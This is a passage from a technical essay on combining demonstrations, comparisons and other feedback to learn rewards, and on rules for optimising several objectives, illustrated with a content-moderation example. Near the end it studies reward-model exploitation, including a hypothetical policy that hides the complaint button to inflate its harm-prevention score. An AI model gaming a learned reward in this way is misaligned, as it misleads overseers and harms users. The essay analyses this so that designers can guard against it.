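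With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model, and when every possible trajectory is an option, it is maximum-entropy IRL. The difficult part is working out what the options were and what each one stands for.

| Feedback | Options | Behaviour that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two results shown | The results themselves |
| Demonstration | Everything the person could have done | The actions themselves |
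| Switching the system off | Off, or leave it running | What it did so far and then nothing, or what it was going to do |
| Praise or criticism | Praise, or criticism | What the system did, or what the person expected it to do |
| A hand-written reward function | Every function the designer might have written | What the system does under each one in the designer's test settings |

The last row means that a system can treat a designer's own formula as evidence about the objective instead of as definitive. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated robot arm that must balance efficiency against its distances from a person and a table. One set of hand-written weights worked in two test settings, but many other sets would have produced the same movements in those settings and different movements in others. After one improved trajectory and one comparison were added, all the sets of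 weights still consistent with the evidence produced the right movements in four settings.

If the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward, their joint probability is the product of their separate probabilities, each with its own β. The system then looks for reward functions that make this product large.

Jeon and colleagues also tested which kind of feedback to request first, using simulated grids where the reward depended on three features. Demonstrations excluded most of the wrong reward functions within the first few requests and then added little. Comparisons worked more slowly but allowed finer distinctions. Combining the two produced better behaviour than demonstrations alone and needed fewer requests than comparisons alone. But the simulated people never made mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show which order is best when demonstrators are unreliable.

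### When the model of the person is wrong

Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong β doesn't change the learned ranking of policies, but their proof applies only to a single source of evidence. With two sources, rescaling the learned reward can't correct a wrong ratio between their β values.

Suppose a moderator chose A over C four times at the end of long shifts, but preferred C to A in three unhurried comparisons. With the scores in the table of policies divided by 10, A leads C by 0.6 if the moderator's weight on free expression is 0.8, and trails by 0.6 if it is 0.2. Each choice of A multiplies the odds of 0.8 against 0.2 by exp(0.6β), where β is the assumed reliability of the source, and each choice of C divides them by the same factor. Starting from even odds, the result is 1.8 to 1 in favour of 0.8 if β is 1 for both sources, but 1.8 to 1 in favour of 0.2 if β is 0.5 for the tired decisions.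 The inferred weight therefore depends on the assumed reliability of each source. A designer can check that assumption by repeating some cases in each format, since the less reliable source should produce more changed answers.

The system may also be wrong about which options the person considered. The online essay *introduction to choice set misspecification in reward* calls this error choice set misspecification. Suppose a moderator's weight on free expression is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The moderator's software offers only A and B, and the moderator picks B. With the original scores and β at 1, the formula gives the weight 0.2 a probability of 75%. If the system wrongly assumes that C was available too, it gives the weight 0.5 a probability of 81%, because someone with a weight of 0.2 would have picked C. A moderator who cares mostly about harm would then appear to weigh harm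 and free expression equally.

Multiplying the probabilities can also fail. Jeon and colleagues note that pieces of feedback are no longer independent when people can choose how to respond. If a moderator switches the whole system off when they could have corrected one decision, this shows that a correction would not have been enough. Jeon and colleagues therefore model the choice of feedback type as another noisy choice, which ruled out more reward functions in a small simulated world. Multiplying the probabilities also counts a misconception twice if it affects both a moderator's decisions and their comparisons.

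Finally, the formula assumes a single reward function behind all the choices. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three people and three answers, x, y and z. The first person ranks them x > y > z, the second y > z > x, and the third z > x > y. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three people prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x. No single reward function can reproduce all three majority preferences.

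### How MORAL works

MORAL, short for Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning, avoids fitting one reward function to demonstrators who disagree. Peschl and colleagues present it as the first work on multi-objective reinforcement learning with learned rewards. It has six steps:

1. Run adversarial IRL separately on each expert's demonstrations. Each run returns a reward function and a policy that imitates the expert. The designer can add a hand-written reward function to the list.
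2. Divide each learned reward function by the size of the return that the expert's own imitation policy earns on it.
3. Start with a probability distribution over the weights. In the experiments, the weights can't be negative, their squares can't add up to more than 1, and all the remaining combinations are equally likely.
4. Combine the reward functions using the average weights, and train a policy on the result for a while.
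5. During this training, sample pairs of trajectories from the policy and keep the pair whose answer should rule out the most weights.
6. Ask a judge which of the two is better, update the distribution, and return to step 4.

The last step uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each set of weights. The new probability is proportional to the old probability times the probability of the judge's answer given those weights. Suppose the weight on free expression is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and the judge prefers A to C. The table shows the update with the scores divided by 10 and with the original scores.

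| Weight | A's lead, scores ÷ 10 | Chance of picking A | New probability | A's lead, original scores | Chance of picking A | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.354 | 0.236 | −6 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.646 | 0.430 | 6 | 0.998 | 0.665 |
| Average weight | | | 0.56 | | | 0.70 |

The average weight starts at 0.5 in both cases. One answer raises it to 0.56 with the smaller scores and to 0.70 with the original scores, which also almost rule out a weight of 0.2. If the judge pressed the wrong button, using the original scores leads to a serious error.

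This is why MORAL normalises the rewards. If one component came from an expert who follows A and the other from an expert who follows C, each expert's own policy would earn 10 points, so step 2 would divide both columns by 10. That has the same effect as reducing β from 1 to 0.1. Normalisation is therefore also an assumption about how far to trust each answer, although it doesn't take into account how consistent the judge is.

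MORAL uses the current weights to predict the judge's answer for each pair, then selects the pair whose answer is hardest to predict, which is the one whose less likely answer has the highest probability. With the original scores, the less likely answer has a probability of 50% for A against C and 39% for either of the other pairs, so the judge first compares A and C. If the judge prefers A, these figures become 17% for A against C, 10% for A against B, and 32% for B against C, so the judge would compare B and C next. That is a sensible choice, because a judge with a weight of 0.5 prefers C to B by 5 points to 4, while one with a weight of 0.8 prefers B by 4 points to 2.

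The rule has a flaw, though. Two identical trajectories also score 50%, the maximum, although comparing them would reveal nothing about the weights.

Step 4 rewards the policy for keeping some randomness, which affects the kind of compromise it reaches. Peschl and colleagues prove that, when the weights sum to 1, the best policy has the smallest weighted average distance from the behaviour that each expert's reward function predicts. This distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is large when the policy often does something the expert would almost never do.

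Suppose one moderator leaves a certain kind of post up 65% of the time, hides it for review 30% of the time and removes it 5% of the time. Another removes it 65% of the time, hides it 30% and leaves it up 5%. Copying a random moderator each time would hide 30% of these posts. MORAL's policy with equal weights would hide 45%, because hiding is the only action that both moderators take fairly often. A compromise benefits only if its weighted sum is high enough. With equal weights, Policy B would still be the least likely of the three policies, because its sum is 4 and the others' is 5.

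### Two simulated worlds

Peschl and colleagues tested MORAL on simulated agents and judges. In the first world, an agent had 75 steps to move around a six-by-six grid containing six lost people and a fire extinguisher. One component of its reward was written by hand and gave 0.1 points for each step spent at the extinguisher and nothing for saving people. The other was learned from 50 demonstrations by an agent trained to save as many people as possible. The judge always preferred the trajectory that saved more people, and used time at the extinguisher only to break ties.

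After 25 questions, the agent saved an average of 5.76 people and spent 40.1 steps fighting the fire. After only ten questions, it already saved everyone consistently but spent less time on the fire. The researchers compared this with the comparison-only method of Christiano and colleagues. An agent trained with that method, using 1,000 questions and twice as many training steps, saved 5.62 people but spent only 12.3 steps on the fire.

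The 40-to-1 difference in the number of questions exaggerates MORAL's advantage. MORAL also had the hand-written fire reward and the 50 demonstrations, and the other method's extra questions were meant to compensate for not having these. MORAL only had to learn how to balance two components, while the other method had to discover both goals from the answers. A fairer conclusion is that a few comparisons are enough when the objectives are already known.

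The second world is more relevant to disputes because the demonstrators disagree. An agent had 50 steps on a 16-by-16 grid with 12 packages to deliver, 12 people to help, 12 dirty tiles to clean and 8 vases. One set of demonstrations came from an agent that helped people and the other from an agent that cleaned tiles, and both tried to avoid the vases. A hand-written reward gave one point per delivery. The judge had a target ratio for the three tasks, such as three deliveries to one person helped and one tile cleaned, and preferred whichever trajectory came closer to it.

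The researchers ran MORAL with every combination of 1, 2 and 3 as the target ratio, using 25 questions each time. Most of the resulting policies came very close to it, and few were clearly worse than another. But the agent broke more vases when the target favoured deliveries, because the hand-written reward had no term for vases. An objective found only in the demonstrations can therefore lose influence as a hand-written objective gets more weight.

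The comparison-only method roughly matched the three target ratios the researchers tested, but its policies weren't Pareto-optimal. For two of the ratios it also didn't learn to avoid vases, perhaps because trajectories with fewer broken vases rarely appeared in its questions. Its simulated judge preferred trajectories closer to MORAL's average results, so this comparison also favours MORAL.

### Careless judges, hostile judges and the single judge

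To imitate careless judges, the researchers replaced some of the answers to 50 questions with random ones. Replacing 10% sharply increased the average distance from the target ratio, and further noise increased it less. Even with 30% random answers, the questions MORAL chose gave slightly better results than random questions with perfect answers. The choice of questions matters, since 50 answers to random questions gave a worse result than 25. But random errors are the easiest kind to tolerate. A judge who always misreads the same sort of post would shift the weights in one direction, and more questions would only make MORAL more confident in the wrong weights.

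To simulate a hostile judge, Peschl and colleagues removed the delivery reward and always preferred the trajectory that broke more vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on, because both demonstrators avoided vases and no mixture of their reward functions with positive weights rewards breaking one. They acknowledge that this protection exists only if every reward function in the mixture is safe.

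The same property prevents a well-meaning judge from correcting a mistake that the experts share. If neither moderator's demonstrations give users a right of appeal, the judge cannot add one by answering questions about the weights. The designer has to find such omissions before step 1 or add a component later.

MORAL's main limit in a dispute is that one person answers the questions. MORAL keeps the experts' disagreement as separate reward functions, but the judge's answers then settle it. Letting several people take turns doesn't solve this, because the update treats all the answers as coming from one person. Suppose one judge prefers A to C and another prefers C to A. With the original scores, MORAL would give a weight of 0.5 a probability of 98% and the other two possible weights 1% each, though the judges' actual weights could be 0.2 and 0.8. With the smaller scores, all three probabilities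 stay close to one third. Neither result shows that two people disagreed, so the choice of judge needs as much justification as the choice of experts.

Peschl and colleagues mention two more practical problems. MORAL generates its questions only from the current policy's behaviour, so it can settle on weights that are better than similar ones but not the best overall. Training a new policy on the learned reward functions also reduced performance, which suggests that those functions depend partly on the situations the original policy visited. A team that wants to reuse them may have to repeat step 1.

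### Joint training for language models

Companies usually train chatbots in stages, with imitation of demonstrations first and RLHF on comparisons afterwards. The demonstrations never reach the reward model. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, propose to train one reward model on both. Their method, AIHF, looks for the reward function that maximises

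w₁ × (log-probability of the demonstrations) + (log-probability of the comparisons).

The first term uses the policy that maximises the current reward minus a penalty for moving too far from the initial model, and the second uses the Bradley–Terry model. Training alternates between updating the policy to score higher on the current reward model and updating the reward model. The reward model update raises the scores of demonstrations relative to the policy's own answers, and of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. If w₁ is zero, only the comparisons affect the reward, as in ordinary RLHF.

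Li and colleagues explain the advantage of joint training by solving a simple case with a fixed list of possible answers. Training in stages adds the scores implied by the demonstrations to those learned from the comparisons. Joint training averages the policies from the two sources, weighting each by its amount of data. Suppose answers A and C each appear in half of 100 demonstrations, and A wins three of four comparisons. Training in stages would choose A 75% of the time, because it doesn't reduce the weight of the comparisons to reflect how few there are. Joint training would choose A (50 + 3)/(100 + 4), or 51%, of the time. Adding scores also exaggerates majorities. If both sources favour A by 70 to 30, training in stages chooses A 84% of the time, and joint training 70%.

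Weighting demonstrations and comparisons by quantity is reasonable when both are noisy evidence of the same goal, but harder to defend when they come from groups that want different things. Suppose moderators wrote 100 demonstrations, 80 of them choosing A, and users made 300 comparisons, of which A won 60. A jointly trained model would choose A in (80 + 60)/(100 + 300), or 35%, of cases. This is closer to the users' 20% than the moderators' 80% because the users supplied more data. Counting each demonstration three times would raise the figure to 50%, so whoever sets w₁ is deciding how much influence each group has, perhaps without noticing.

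The experiments mostly support joint training. In one test with a 1-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues used 10,000 demonstrations and scored the results with a separate reward model.

| Comparisons used | RLHF in stages | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.710 | 1.167 |
| 10,000 | 0.896 | 1.190 |

Joint training helped most when comparisons were scarce. But the "demonstrations" were the preferred answers from the comparison dataset, so this test provides little evidence about combining two independent sources.

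A test on three simulated robots separated the two sources of data better. The demonstrations came from the best runs, and the comparisons covered only poor and middling ones. Ordinary RLHF did not improve on imitation, while joint training did much better. Demonstrations should help in this situation because the comparisons included no excellent runs.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 208,000 demonstrations and 61,000 comparisons from separate datasets. The model averaged 64.8% on six standard tests, against 63.2% for a popular method that trains directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. The tests cover subjects such as mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, where people seldom disagree about what counts as a good answer. The reward model improved mainly on reasoning, where its accuracy was 76.8%, against 69.2% for a reward model trained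 only on comparisons. On safety, accuracy rose only from 63.7% to 64.0%, and it fell slightly on both kinds of chat.

Joint training has since become a general framework. In their October 2026 tutorial, Zeng and colleagues show that ordinary RLHF and several newer methods are special cases or simplifications of it. All the versions that keep an explicit reward still learn a single reward, so they combine types of evidence without separating objectives.

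In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) present PARED, a method that uses demonstrations alone to learn an explicit reward over a small set of features of each response. They also use it to train a single policy that adapts its responses to different audiences. A moderation team could more easily inspect and discuss a list of features than a single score from a neural network, though it would still have to agree on which features to include.

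### Can comparisons alone recover the reward vector?

MORAL needs demonstrations to build its reward vector. Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, set out to recover one from noisy comparisons alone. Their main theorem states that the number of comparisons needed is at most proportional to

d × log(1/δ) / ε²,

where d is the number of objectives, ε is the acceptable error and δ is the acceptable probability of failure. Doubling the number of objectives would double the number of comparisons, and halving the error would quadruple it.

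The proof is narrower than the title suggests. It assumes that every trajectory's return on every objective is already known, and fits a logistic regression to the judge's answers, which recovers the weights but not the reward functions. In the moderation example, somebody would still have to supply the returns for free expression and harm prevention.

The argument about ε also has a gap. The proof first bounds the error in the model's average fit, then takes a square root to convert this into an error in the weights. These steps require a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε⁴, so halving the error would take 16 times as many. The theorem's faster rate is normal for logistic regression under suitable conditions, so it may well be right, but this proof doesn't establish it.

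A designer can check the other assumptions. The compared trajectories have to differ in enough ways. If judges only compare A with C, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 predict the same answers as weights of 1 and 0.6, because A leads by 4 points either way. Comparisons between A and B can distinguish the two sets of weights, since A leads B by 3 points under the first and 3.6 under the second. The judge must also add up weighted scores, which Cherukuri and Lala acknowledge real people may not do. The moderator who always picks B breaks this assumption, and more comparisons wouldn't help.

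The theory allows for a range of weights instead of a single set, so it might accommodate people who disagree, but the designer must already know which answers belong together, because the proof requires separate batches of answers that cover the range's extremes. The main experiment, a simulated thermostat that balances energy use against comfort, had one judge, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. The method produced its range by repeatedly resampling that judge's answers, so the width of the range measured uncertainty about one judge's weights. The average estimate was 0.23 and 0.77. In a separate comparison, the method's average error was 0.136, almost the same as the 0.139 of an ordinary logistic regression that returned a single set of weights.

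The theorem therefore best fits the second half of MORAL, where the scores already come from the experts' reward functions and the remaining task is to estimate one judge's weights. A team with several judges should record who gave each answer and estimate each person's weights separately, which multiplies the number of comparisons needed by the number of judges.

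## Optimising several learned objectives at once

After learning a reward vector, a team still has to use it to train a policy. Training requires a rule for comparing policies that do well on different objectives, and rules that all sound reasonable can lead to different policies from the same scores.

### Five rules for choosing a policy

Let J₁ be a policy's average return on free expression and J₂ its average return on harm prevention. The table shows what each of five common rules selects from policies A (J₁ = 10, J₂ = 0), B (J₁ = 4, J₂ = 4) and C (J₁ = 0, J₂ = 10).

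| Rule | Formula | Choice | Suitable when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Maximise w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ | A or C | People accept any loss on one objective for a large enough gain on another |
| Worst score | Maximise the smaller of J₁ and J₂ | B | Each objective stands for a group that nobody wants to sacrifice |
| Strict priority for harm prevention | Maximise J₂, and use J₁ only to break ties | C | No gain in expression could justify any extra harm |
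| Thresholds of 3 | Maximise the number of objectives that score at least 3 | B | Scores above an agreed level hardly matter |
| Constraint | Maximise J₁ among policies with J₂ of at least 3 | B | One objective has a legal or agreed minimum |

The weighted sum never picks B, because A or C always scores at least 5 and B scores only 4. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, describe policies like B as lying in a concave region of the Pareto front, where it bends inwards. If B scored 6 on both objectives, the front would bulge outwards and B would win for weights between 0.4 and 0.6.

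*Chebyshev scalarisation* adds weights to the worst-score rule. It minimises the larger of

w₁(z₁ − J₁) and w₂(z₂ − J₂),

where z₁ and z₂ are the best scores available on each objective, here 10 and 10. At equal weights, A and C each fall short by 10 on one objective, which counts as 5, while B falls short by 6 on both, which counts as 3. B therefore wins, and it keeps winning while the weight on free expression is between 0.375 and 0.625. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) compares three ways of scalarising and recommends this one. Its weakness is that it looks only at the largest shortfall. At equal weights it can't distinguish B from a policy that scores 4 and 9, so designers often add a small weighted sum to break ties.

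Under strict priority, a policy that scored 9 on free expression and 9.99 on harm prevention would still lose to C. Estimated returns almost never tie exactly, so the lower objective would rarely affect the choice. Some versions therefore treat scores within an agreed margin as tied. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) identify a case where strict priority is appropriate: one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes an option worse than every safe one. In their example, an agent gives up a large reward to reduce the probability of disaster, and pursues the reward only where doing so adds no risk. Every moderation policy leaves some chance of missing a real threat, so a network with this preference would minimise that chance however much this restricted free expression.

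If the designer computes a set of policies instead of one, the search method limits which policies people can choose from. An algorithm that uses weighted sums finds the *convex hull*, the policies that are each best under some weights (here A and C), while one that searches for the whole Pareto front also finds B.

### Tossing a coin between A and C

Defenders of the weighted sum can reply that nobody should want B, since tossing a coin to choose between A and C scores 5 on average on both objectives. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves in general that the average return of such a mixture is the weighted average of the two policies' returns. If mixtures are allowed, B is no longer Pareto-optimal, so it was correct to reject it.

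More generally, mixtures of the policies that weighted sums can find are enough to construct the whole Pareto front, according to *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014). *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds that, for any rule that always counts an improvement on one objective as better, the best policy is a mixture of no more non-random policies than there are objectives.

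The weights alone still don't determine which mixture to use. At equal weights, A, C and every lottery between them tie at 5, and at any other weights A or C wins outright. Under the worst-score rule, however, the best choice is an even coin toss between A and C. Under the constraint in the table, the best lottery chooses A 70% of the time and C 30%, which scores 7 on free expression and exactly the required 3 on harm prevention.

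However, the lottery scores well only on average. If f is the rule that turns several scores into one, a designer can maximise either

f(average returns) or the average of f(returns in each case).

Researchers call these *scalarised expected returns* and *expected scalarised returns*. Hayes and colleagues note that they lead to the same policies when f is a weighted sum but to significantly different ones when it isn't. If f returns the smaller score, the coin toss gets 5 by the first formula but 0 by the second, because every case scores 0 on one objective. B gets 4 by both formulas, provided it treats every case alike.

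*Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) recommends the first formula when people's benefit depends on the average over many runs, and the second when a single run matters. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of a patient weighing a better chance of a cure against side effects, who cares about their own outcome, not the average patient's. Similarly, if the network tosses a coin to decide whether to remove a death threat, someone who received a threat that stays up gains nothing from the removal of a threat sent to someone else.

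The designer therefore has to decide what counts as a case. If it is a single post, the coin toss is unacceptable. If it is a user's experience over a month, a separate toss for each post would give most active users roughly 5 on both objectives, while a single toss per user would leave half of them under A the whole time. It would work better than either to keep a tally for each user and apply whichever policy has been used less, though the combined policy would then have to consider the tally as well as the post. B's advantage also depends on its consistency. If it averages 4 and 4 by treating some posts as A would and others as C would, it protects individuals no better than the coin toss.

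### Can one reward express every goal?

The choice of rule is part of a wider dispute about whether a single reward is enough. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that all the abilities we associate with intelligence serve to maximise reward. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness, for example, would need perception, memory and language to do its job well. They define reward as a single number and say it can represent "weighted combinations of objectives" and attitudes to risk. They distinguish their proposal from the older *reward hypothesis*, which holds that every goal can be expressed as maximising the sum of such rewards.

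Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted combinations miss the concave parts of the front and that no single number can represent strict priority. They also argue that a system that receives its rewards separately can learn about goals it isn't yet pursuing, and so adapt quickly if the weights change. The lottery resolves the objection about concave fronts when only averages matter, but not the others.

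Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which preferences a single reward can express. They prove, with a computer-checked version of the theorem, that a reward given step by step can represent someone's preferences if and only if these satisfy five conditions:

- *Completeness:* for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity:* someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z.
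- *Independence:* mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- *Continuity:* if x is better than y and y is better than z, some lottery between x and z is exactly as good as y.
- *Temporal indifference:* putting the same step before two possible futures can change the strength of a preference between them by a fixed factor, but can't reverse it.

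The worst-score rule violates independence. A and C each have a worst score of 0, so the rule ranks them equally. Independence requires them to stay equal when each is mixed half and half with C, but the mixture of A and C has a worst score of 5, while C mixed with itself still has 0. Strict priority violates continuity, and Bowling and colleagues show that constraints can violate both independence and continuity. The moderator who has no preference between A and C, even after a small improvement to A, violates completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the general point that a single reward can't represent values that people can't compare.

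Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that if a single step-by-step reward ranks all policies in the same order as a rule based on several average returns, that rule must be equivalent to a weighted sum. Requiring the whole ranking to match is a strong demand. It is easier to match only the best policy, since a reward of 1 for doing what a given policy would do, and 0 otherwise, makes that policy the best. But that reward is useless for comparing other policies, and training in a complex environment seldom finds the best one.

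A reader commenting on Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert's essay, *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, objected that combining separate values with a fixed formula just produces a more complicated single objective. In one sense it does, since the worst of two averages is a single number. But that number isn't a sum of rewards for individual steps, which is what ordinary reinforcement learning maximises. The distinction matters less for a chatbot whose trajectory is one answer. The designer can apply the worst-score rule to each answer by rewarding it with the lower of its two scores.

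The same commenter also favoured keeping the values separate because people can then inspect them and change the formula while the system is running. When objectives are disputed, these advantages seem more important to me than what a single reward can express in theory.

### Training language models on several rewards

MODPO, the method behind Tsoi and Dönmez's models, is short for Multi-Objective Direct Preference Optimization. It extends DPO, which trains a language model directly on comparisons. For each compared pair, let d be how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one, relative to the reference model. DPO minimises

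−log σ(b × d),

where σ is the logistic function and b controls how far the model may move from the reference. MODPO adds a reward model for another objective and minimises

−log σ(z), with z = [b × d − (1 − w) × m] / w.

Here w is the weight on the objective that the comparisons measure, such as helpfulness, and m is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score on the other objective, such as safety.

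To see where z comes from, consider a model that has found the best balance between the weighted reward and the penalty for moving away from the reference. For that model,

b × d = w × (lead on helpfulness) + (1 − w) × m.

Solving for the lead on helpfulness gives z, which the Bradley–Terry model converts into the probability of the recorded choice. Suppose an answer leads by 1 point on helpfulness and trails by 3 on safety. If each objective has a weight of 0.5, the target for b × d is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, so training shifts the model towards the safer answer. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.9 and safety 0.1, the target is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so training favours the more helpful answer.

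MODPO still uses a weighted sum, but a language model already samples its answers from a probability distribution, and the penalty for moving away from the reference model keeps it from always giving the same one. Changing the weight therefore shifts the mixture of answers gradually instead of switching from A to C. The main drawback is that each weight needs a separate training run.

*Safe RLHF* uses a constraint instead of fixed weights. As Paunova (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, explains, it maximises average helpfulness while keeping an average harm cost below a limit. In practice, training maximises

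helpfulness − λ × harm cost,

and raises λ whenever the cost exceeds the limit. This is a weighted sum whose weight adjusts itself, so it has the same blind spot. With the requirement that J₂ be at least 3, the quantity to maximise is J₁ + λ(J₂ − 3), which is 10 − 3λ for A, 4 + λ for B and 7λ for C. A wins when λ is below 1 and C wins when it is above 1. Training would hover around 1 and approach the 70–30 lottery without ever choosing B, although B meets the constraint.

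Paunova recommends hard constraints for safety on the grounds that they guarantee compliance, but warns that they can make models refuse harmless requests. In Safe RLHF, the guarantee doesn't cover individual answers. The method limits the average of a learned cost, so many harmless answers can offset a few very harmful ones. A team that needs every answer to meet the limit has to check each one separately.

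Two other approaches let people change the trade-off after training. A model can receive the weights along with the prompt, having practised on randomly drawn weights. A variant called Rewards-in-Context puts the desired scores in the prompt, though a user could then ask for a combination that no model can achieve. *Rewarded soups* trains one model for each objective and averages their parameters:

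merged parameters = α × (parameters of model 1) + (1 − α) × (parameters of model 2).

Paunova reports that merging two trained models comes surprisingly close to the Pareto front. Merging creates a third model whose scores nobody knows until they test it, whereas a lottery uses one of the two original models each time, and its average score is known in advance.

### Covering many trade-offs with a few models

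Tsoi and Dönmez measured how well a few trained models can stand in for many. Using a dataset in which helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, they trained 7-billion-parameter models at the weights 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 on helpfulness. For target weights halfway between these, they compared a model trained directly at the target weight with three substitutes: the nearest of the six models, the nearest of three models (at 0, 0.5 and 1), and a merger of the target's two neighbours among the six. The table shows each substitute's average distance from the directly trained model, in the units of the reward models that scored the answers.

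| Substitute | Helpfulness gap | Harmlessness gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest of six models | 1.06 | 2.32 | 1.69 |
| Nearest of three models | 2.01 | 2.79 | 2.40 |
| Merger of two neighbours | 1.11 | 1.18 | 1.14 |

Merging came closest to direct training overall, mostly because of its harmlessness results. At a weight of 0.9, however, the merged model's helpfulness was far from that of the directly trained model. Choosing the nearest model worked worst at 0.1. In half of the ten comparisons for merging, the researchers couldn't detect a difference from direct training, though there may have been one. They again trained each model only once, and they tested merging only at the midpoint between neighbours. They recommend merging or reusing models for approximate coverage, and training directly when the exact behaviour at a weight matters.

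Better training could also move the whole front outwards. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compromise*, argue that weighted sums often stall because the objectives' pulls on the model cancel out, even when a better policy lies beyond a temporary loss on one objective. Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus, gives each word of an answer an *advantage* on each objective, meaning how much better or worse it is than expected. If a word has a negative advantage on one objective and a positive combined advantage S on the others, the method multiplies the negative one by

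2σ(−S/τ),

where τ is a setting called the temperature. The multiplier is close to 1 when S is small compared with τ, and close to 0 when S is large.

On a set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored an average of 7.49 with a language-model judge. The best rival multi-objective method scored 7.03 and rewarded soups 6.18. One of the models trained on a single objective also beat both rivals, with 7.13, so they were weak comparisons. Results did not rise or fall steadily with temperature. In a test on humour and helpfulness, the two scores added up to 2.72 at a temperature of 0.05, 1.66 at 0.5 and 2.38 at 1. Chance differences between runs may partly explain this pattern.

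The formula is also worrying for safety because the multiplier on a loss depends on how much the other objectives gain, but not on the size of the loss. Suppose a word gains 0.5 on free expression and loses 3 on harm prevention. With equal weights, the ordinary sum is 0.25 − 1.5 = −1.25, so training discourages the word. At a temperature of 0.05, the multiplier is about 0.0001, so the loss almost disappears and training encourages the word. Tan and colleagues prove that this leniency fades as training settles, but acknowledge that it might last for long periods in noisy conditions. A team should perhaps exempt from the multiplier any objective for which a temporary loss would be unacceptable.

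### Rewards on different scales

A weighted sum also depends on the units of each reward. If the network multiplied every harm prevention score by 10, C's score would be 100, and weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would give C a sum of 30 against A's 7. The system would then choose C instead of A, even though the moderators' values had not changed.

When learned rewards are combined, a contested objective can lose influence without anyone deciding that it should, and the loss is easy to miss. A Bradley–Terry model spreads scores further apart when annotators agree more. If 95% of them agree on which of two answers is more polite, the fitted score gap is ln 19, or about 2.9 points. If only 60% agree on which is less harmful, the gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.4. With equal weights, politeness would then count about seven times as much as harm in that comparison because people disagree more about harm.

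Rescaling every objective to run from 0 to 1 is a common remedy, but the result depends on which policies are available. With equal weights, A and C tie. Adding a policy that scores 5 on free expression and −10 on harm prevention doubles the range for harm prevention, so each point on it counts half as much. After rescaling, A scores 0.75 and C scores 0.5, so A now wins because of an added policy that nobody wants. It is safer to fix the ends of each scale in advance, using outcomes that people understand.

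Another approach limits how much one reward can affect the result. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains search agents on the correctness of their final answer, from 0 to 1, plus a bonus, also from 0 to 1, for finding useful material along the way. The bonus has a weight of 0.25, so a fully correct answer always outranks a completely wrong one. It can still reverse smaller differences, since an answer with a correctness of 0.4 and a full bonus beats one with 0.5 and no bonus. Before training with the bonus, the researchers tried several weights on thousands of saved trajectories and counted how often the bonus reversed the order of two answers. This is an easy test that a moderation team could copy. Smith and colleagues regard the general problem of how to scale different values as unsolved.

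### How optimisation exploits errors in learned rewards

All these rules treat the scores as correct, but a learned reward is an estimate. Optimisation favours policies with high estimates, including those whose estimates are too high. Suppose a system generates several equally good answers and keeps the one with the highest score, and the reward model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the highest score will be too high by 0.6 points with 2 answers, 1.5 with 10 and 2.5 with 100.

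Exaggeration is harmful when whatever raises the score also makes the answer worse. Training increases this risk because it moves the model towards kinds of answers that people never judged, so the reward model has little data for scoring them. The long, repetitive answers of the UltraFeedback models may be an example.

Smith and colleagues argue that having several objectives reduces the danger, since each can limit excesses in pursuit of the others. An objective for human autonomy, for instance, would count against making people happy in a "gilded cage". Whether this works depends on the rule for combining the scores. Suppose the harm prevention model relies on the number of user complaints, and a policy X hides the complaint button. X's true scores are 3 on free expression and 0 on harm prevention, but the model raises the second to 12. With equal weights, X's weighted sum is 7.5, which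 beats the 5 of A and C. Its worst score is 3, which loses to B's 4. One inflated score can make up for low scores on all the other objectives in a weighted sum, whereas the worst-score rule is misled only if every low score is inflated. However, under the worst-score rule, one score that is wrongly too low can exclude a good policy.

Smith and colleagues prefer a smoother rule that is also cautious because it weights losses more than equal gains. One such rule sums −exp(−score) over the objectives. B wins with the highest total, −0.037, compared with −0.050 for X and −1.0 each for A and C.

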